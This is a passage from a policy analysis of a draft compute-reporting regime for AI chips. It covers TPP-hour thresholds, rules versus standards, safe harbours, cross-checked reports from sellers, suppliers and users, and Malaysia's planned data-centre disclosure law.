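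The draft was written with these seven forms in mind, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The affiliates are its weakest case, because the result depends on somebody disclosing that they are affiliated. If they hid the connection, each would still have about 53 million TPP, just over half the capacity limit, and would have to send a short notice, so the authority would have three notices to compare. If six affiliates split the same capacity, none would have to send a notice, and only the suppliers' reports would show the purchases.

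### Rules, standards and the cost of vagueness

Companies will object that phrases such as "for its purposes" and "nothing significant" are vague, and that vague duties are expensive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers a framework for this objection, distinguishing rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as "report above 300 billion TPP-hours", has its content before people act. A standard, such as "report large amounts of compute", gets much of its content afterwards, when an official or a court applies it. Standards typically cost less to write than rules but tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

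A rule is worth writing when the same question comes up often. Suppose a rule takes officials 2,000 hours to write and five hours to apply to each contract, while a standard takes 200 hours to write and 50 to apply. For n contracts, the rule takes 2,000 + 5n hours and the standard takes 200 + 50n, so the rule saves time when there are more than 40 contracts. Hourly rentals of H100s will come up far more often than that, which justifies compiling a TPP table and a price table. An arrangement like Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business may come up twice in a decade, so writing a detailed rule for every such arrangement would waste time.

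Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires, which favours relying mostly on fixed numbers. He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. This distinction helps to answer critics who might call the draft both complicated and vague, because those faults are in different clauses. Clause 1 is complicated but can be calculated in a spreadsheet, whereas nobody can be sure how an official will read Clause 7, even though it is short.

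*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* partly defends standards. It considers a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance would cost each company. Under a standard, companies act first, and the regulator learns about their costs from what they do before deciding what to require. Companies may guess wrong and have to adjust, so standards are more attractive when adjusting costs little. A company that misreads a reporting duty files a late report, while one that misreads a licensing rule might have to cancel a five-year contract. Vagueness that would be intolerable in the November 2026 rule may therefore be acceptable in a reporting threshold.

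It still has a drawback. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after that rule took effect, Malaysia's trade ministry had not yet issued an official notice to data centres because it was waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. Some operators had only until February to obtain a licence.

The draft's numerical limits settle most cases, and two safe harbours would settle some of the rest. First, a supplier wouldn't have to ask about a customer's affiliates until it had supplied that customer with a total of 30 billion TPP-hours in 12 months, a tenth of the full limit. Second, above that level, a supplier that obtained a signed list of affiliates and checked it against public company registers wouldn't be liable if the list turned out to be false, unless it knew the list was false. The customer would be liable instead.

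Both safe harbours protect people who have checked honestly. Safe harbours for particular structures are riskier because companies can arrange their deals to fit them. If the authority exempted every joint venture in which no partner held half the shares, developers could copy the partnership that Beazer used to buy shares in Koppers.

For the remaining doubtful cases, a company could describe the planned deal to the authority and ask for an advance ruling, which the authority would have to give within, say, 15 working days. The ruling would bind the authority as long as the described facts stayed true, and the authority would publish it without names so that others could rely on the reasoning. Each ruling should expire after two years. BIS's 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing had no such limit, and lawyers were still arguing about its effect on AI chips 17 years later.

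### Who would report unnecessarily

Scientific computing is the clearest case of over-reporting. Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee, has about 37,600 AMD chips with a TPP of roughly 6,100 each. Together they provide about 230 million TPP, or about two trillion TPP-hours a year, nearly seven times the quantity limit. But many research teams share the machine. A team with a million hours on Frontier's four-chip nodes obtains about 24.5 billion TPP-hours, which is well below the limit, so only the laboratory running Frontier would report.

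TPP also exaggerates how much computing many scientists get. Weather and physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, at which an H100 reaches a TPP of about 4,300 instead of 15,824. If a physicist rents H100s for such work, the record will show nearly four times as many TPP-hours as the work can use. Counting 64-bit work at the lower value would be more accurate, but customers could then reduce their recorded TPP-hours by falsely claiming to run 64-bit simulations.

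A cloud reseller's total should include resold hours only if the reseller can't assign them to a named customer. If all resold hours counted, resellers would appear to be among the largest users in the world. The rule also gives resellers a reason to find out who their large customers are.

Companies that run finished models would probably be the largest group. A business that keeps 2,164 H100s busy all year answering customers' questions crosses the quantity limit, at a cost of about $52 million. No public count of such businesses exists, but the supply of chips caps their number. CoreWeave had about 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. If all of them were H100s, at most about 115 customers could have held enough to cross the limit over a year. The actual number was surely much lower, since big customers take far more than the minimum. Across the whole industry, a few hundred reporting companies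 seems a reasonable guess.

In a purpose declaration, each user would state what share of its hours went to training, answering questions, scientific work and resale. The November 2026 rule contains a precedent, the online report that Holland & Knight describe for commercial recommender systems. That declaration is a condition of an exemption from licensing, but the draft would use the declaration only to determine how many further questions the authority asks, so a false one would gain the user less. The authority could accept only the short notice from a weather service and still ask a chatbot company for the full report.

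The two stages would also save a good deal of work. BIS's 2024 estimate of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies comes to about 333 hours each. At that rate, 200 companies would spend about 67,000 hours. If all 200 instead spent ten hours on a short notice and only 40 had to complete the full report, the total would be about 15,300 hours. These company numbers are guesses, but the saving would be large under any similar assumptions.

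### Reports from sellers, suppliers and users

An authority that receives only the user's report cannot tell what it omits. Heim and colleagues note that oversight of frontier AI often depends on companies' reports about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. They compare compute providers to airlines, which governments already require to keep passenger records and verify identities. The draft would give each party a duty based on the records it already keeps.

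| Who reports | What | How often | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Buyer and its parent company, destination, chip type, TPP, quantity | Monthly | Customs records and the supplier's inventory |
| Supplier of compute | Chips at each site; TPP-hours for each user above 30 billion in 12 months; own use; idle time | Monthly | Sellers' reports, power use and users' reports |
| User | Affiliates, purposes and compute from every supplier, including foreign ones | At half the limit and at the full limit | Suppliers' reports |

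Some sellers already have a limited version of this duty, because the November 2026 rule requires monthly reports for some shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. According to the National Law Review, exporters must report the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The draft would require little else from a seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires the recipient of certain licensed chips to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

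The authority could compare the hours a supplier reports with the hours its chips could provide. A supplier with 40,000 H100s has about 456 billion TPP-hours available in a 30-day month. If it reports 300 billion for customers, 60 billion for its own use and 50 billion of idle time, 46 billion are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 4,000 chips running all month. The explanation may be an unreported customer, chips that have been moved elsewhere or a clerical error. The authority would know which supplier to ask, and random inspections would discourage suppliers from reporting every missing hour as idle.

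Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use is the nearest thing to such a system. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced it on 12 November 2026 and said the government also needed to know the data centres' locations and the operators and large cloud companies behind them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Only 55 of the 117 approved data-centre projects had started operating. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a news report from the same day, says the government is only considering a law. This more cautious account seems right for now, because The Straits Times reports that the bill still needs government approval and should reach parliament in 2027.

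Johari was mainly concerned about smuggling. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* records that he had not yet seen documents proving this, and that investigators would check shipping manifests and customs declarations. If 10,000 chips entered the country and the data centre's meter showed almost no power use, the authorities would have reason to inspect it.

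They can't learn much more than that from power use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that it is virtually impossible to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power, and the power used by other machines and cooling varies from site to site. Suppose a site uses 14 megawatts, half of it for chips running at their rated power. It could hold 10,000 H100s with a total of 158 million TPP, or 7,000 B200s with 252 million. Chips may also sit uninstalled for months, using no power. The article concludes that reliable checks need a physical inventory or a way to track individual processors. The minister hadn't said whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections.

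Malaysia also lacks the seller's side of the comparison. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers. BIS should soon have much of that list, since advanced chips bound for Malaysia now generally need either a licence application or a monthly report. It may not share the names, because they are commercially sensitive and it collects them for its own enforcement.

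The planned disclosure has since narrowed to cover only chips subject to US export controls, so a data centre could run entirely on chips designed to fall just outside those controls and declare none of them. The narrower scope is sensible if a government wants to enforce American restrictions, but it repeats the mistake that made the A800 possible if the government wants to know how much compute its data centres supply.

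Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that landlords of co-location sites may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers. He recommended a secure and confidential channel for reports. Under the draft, the landlord would report only each tenant's name and metered power, which it already needs for billing. The tenant would report the chips and the customers, because it owns the chips and knows who its customers are.
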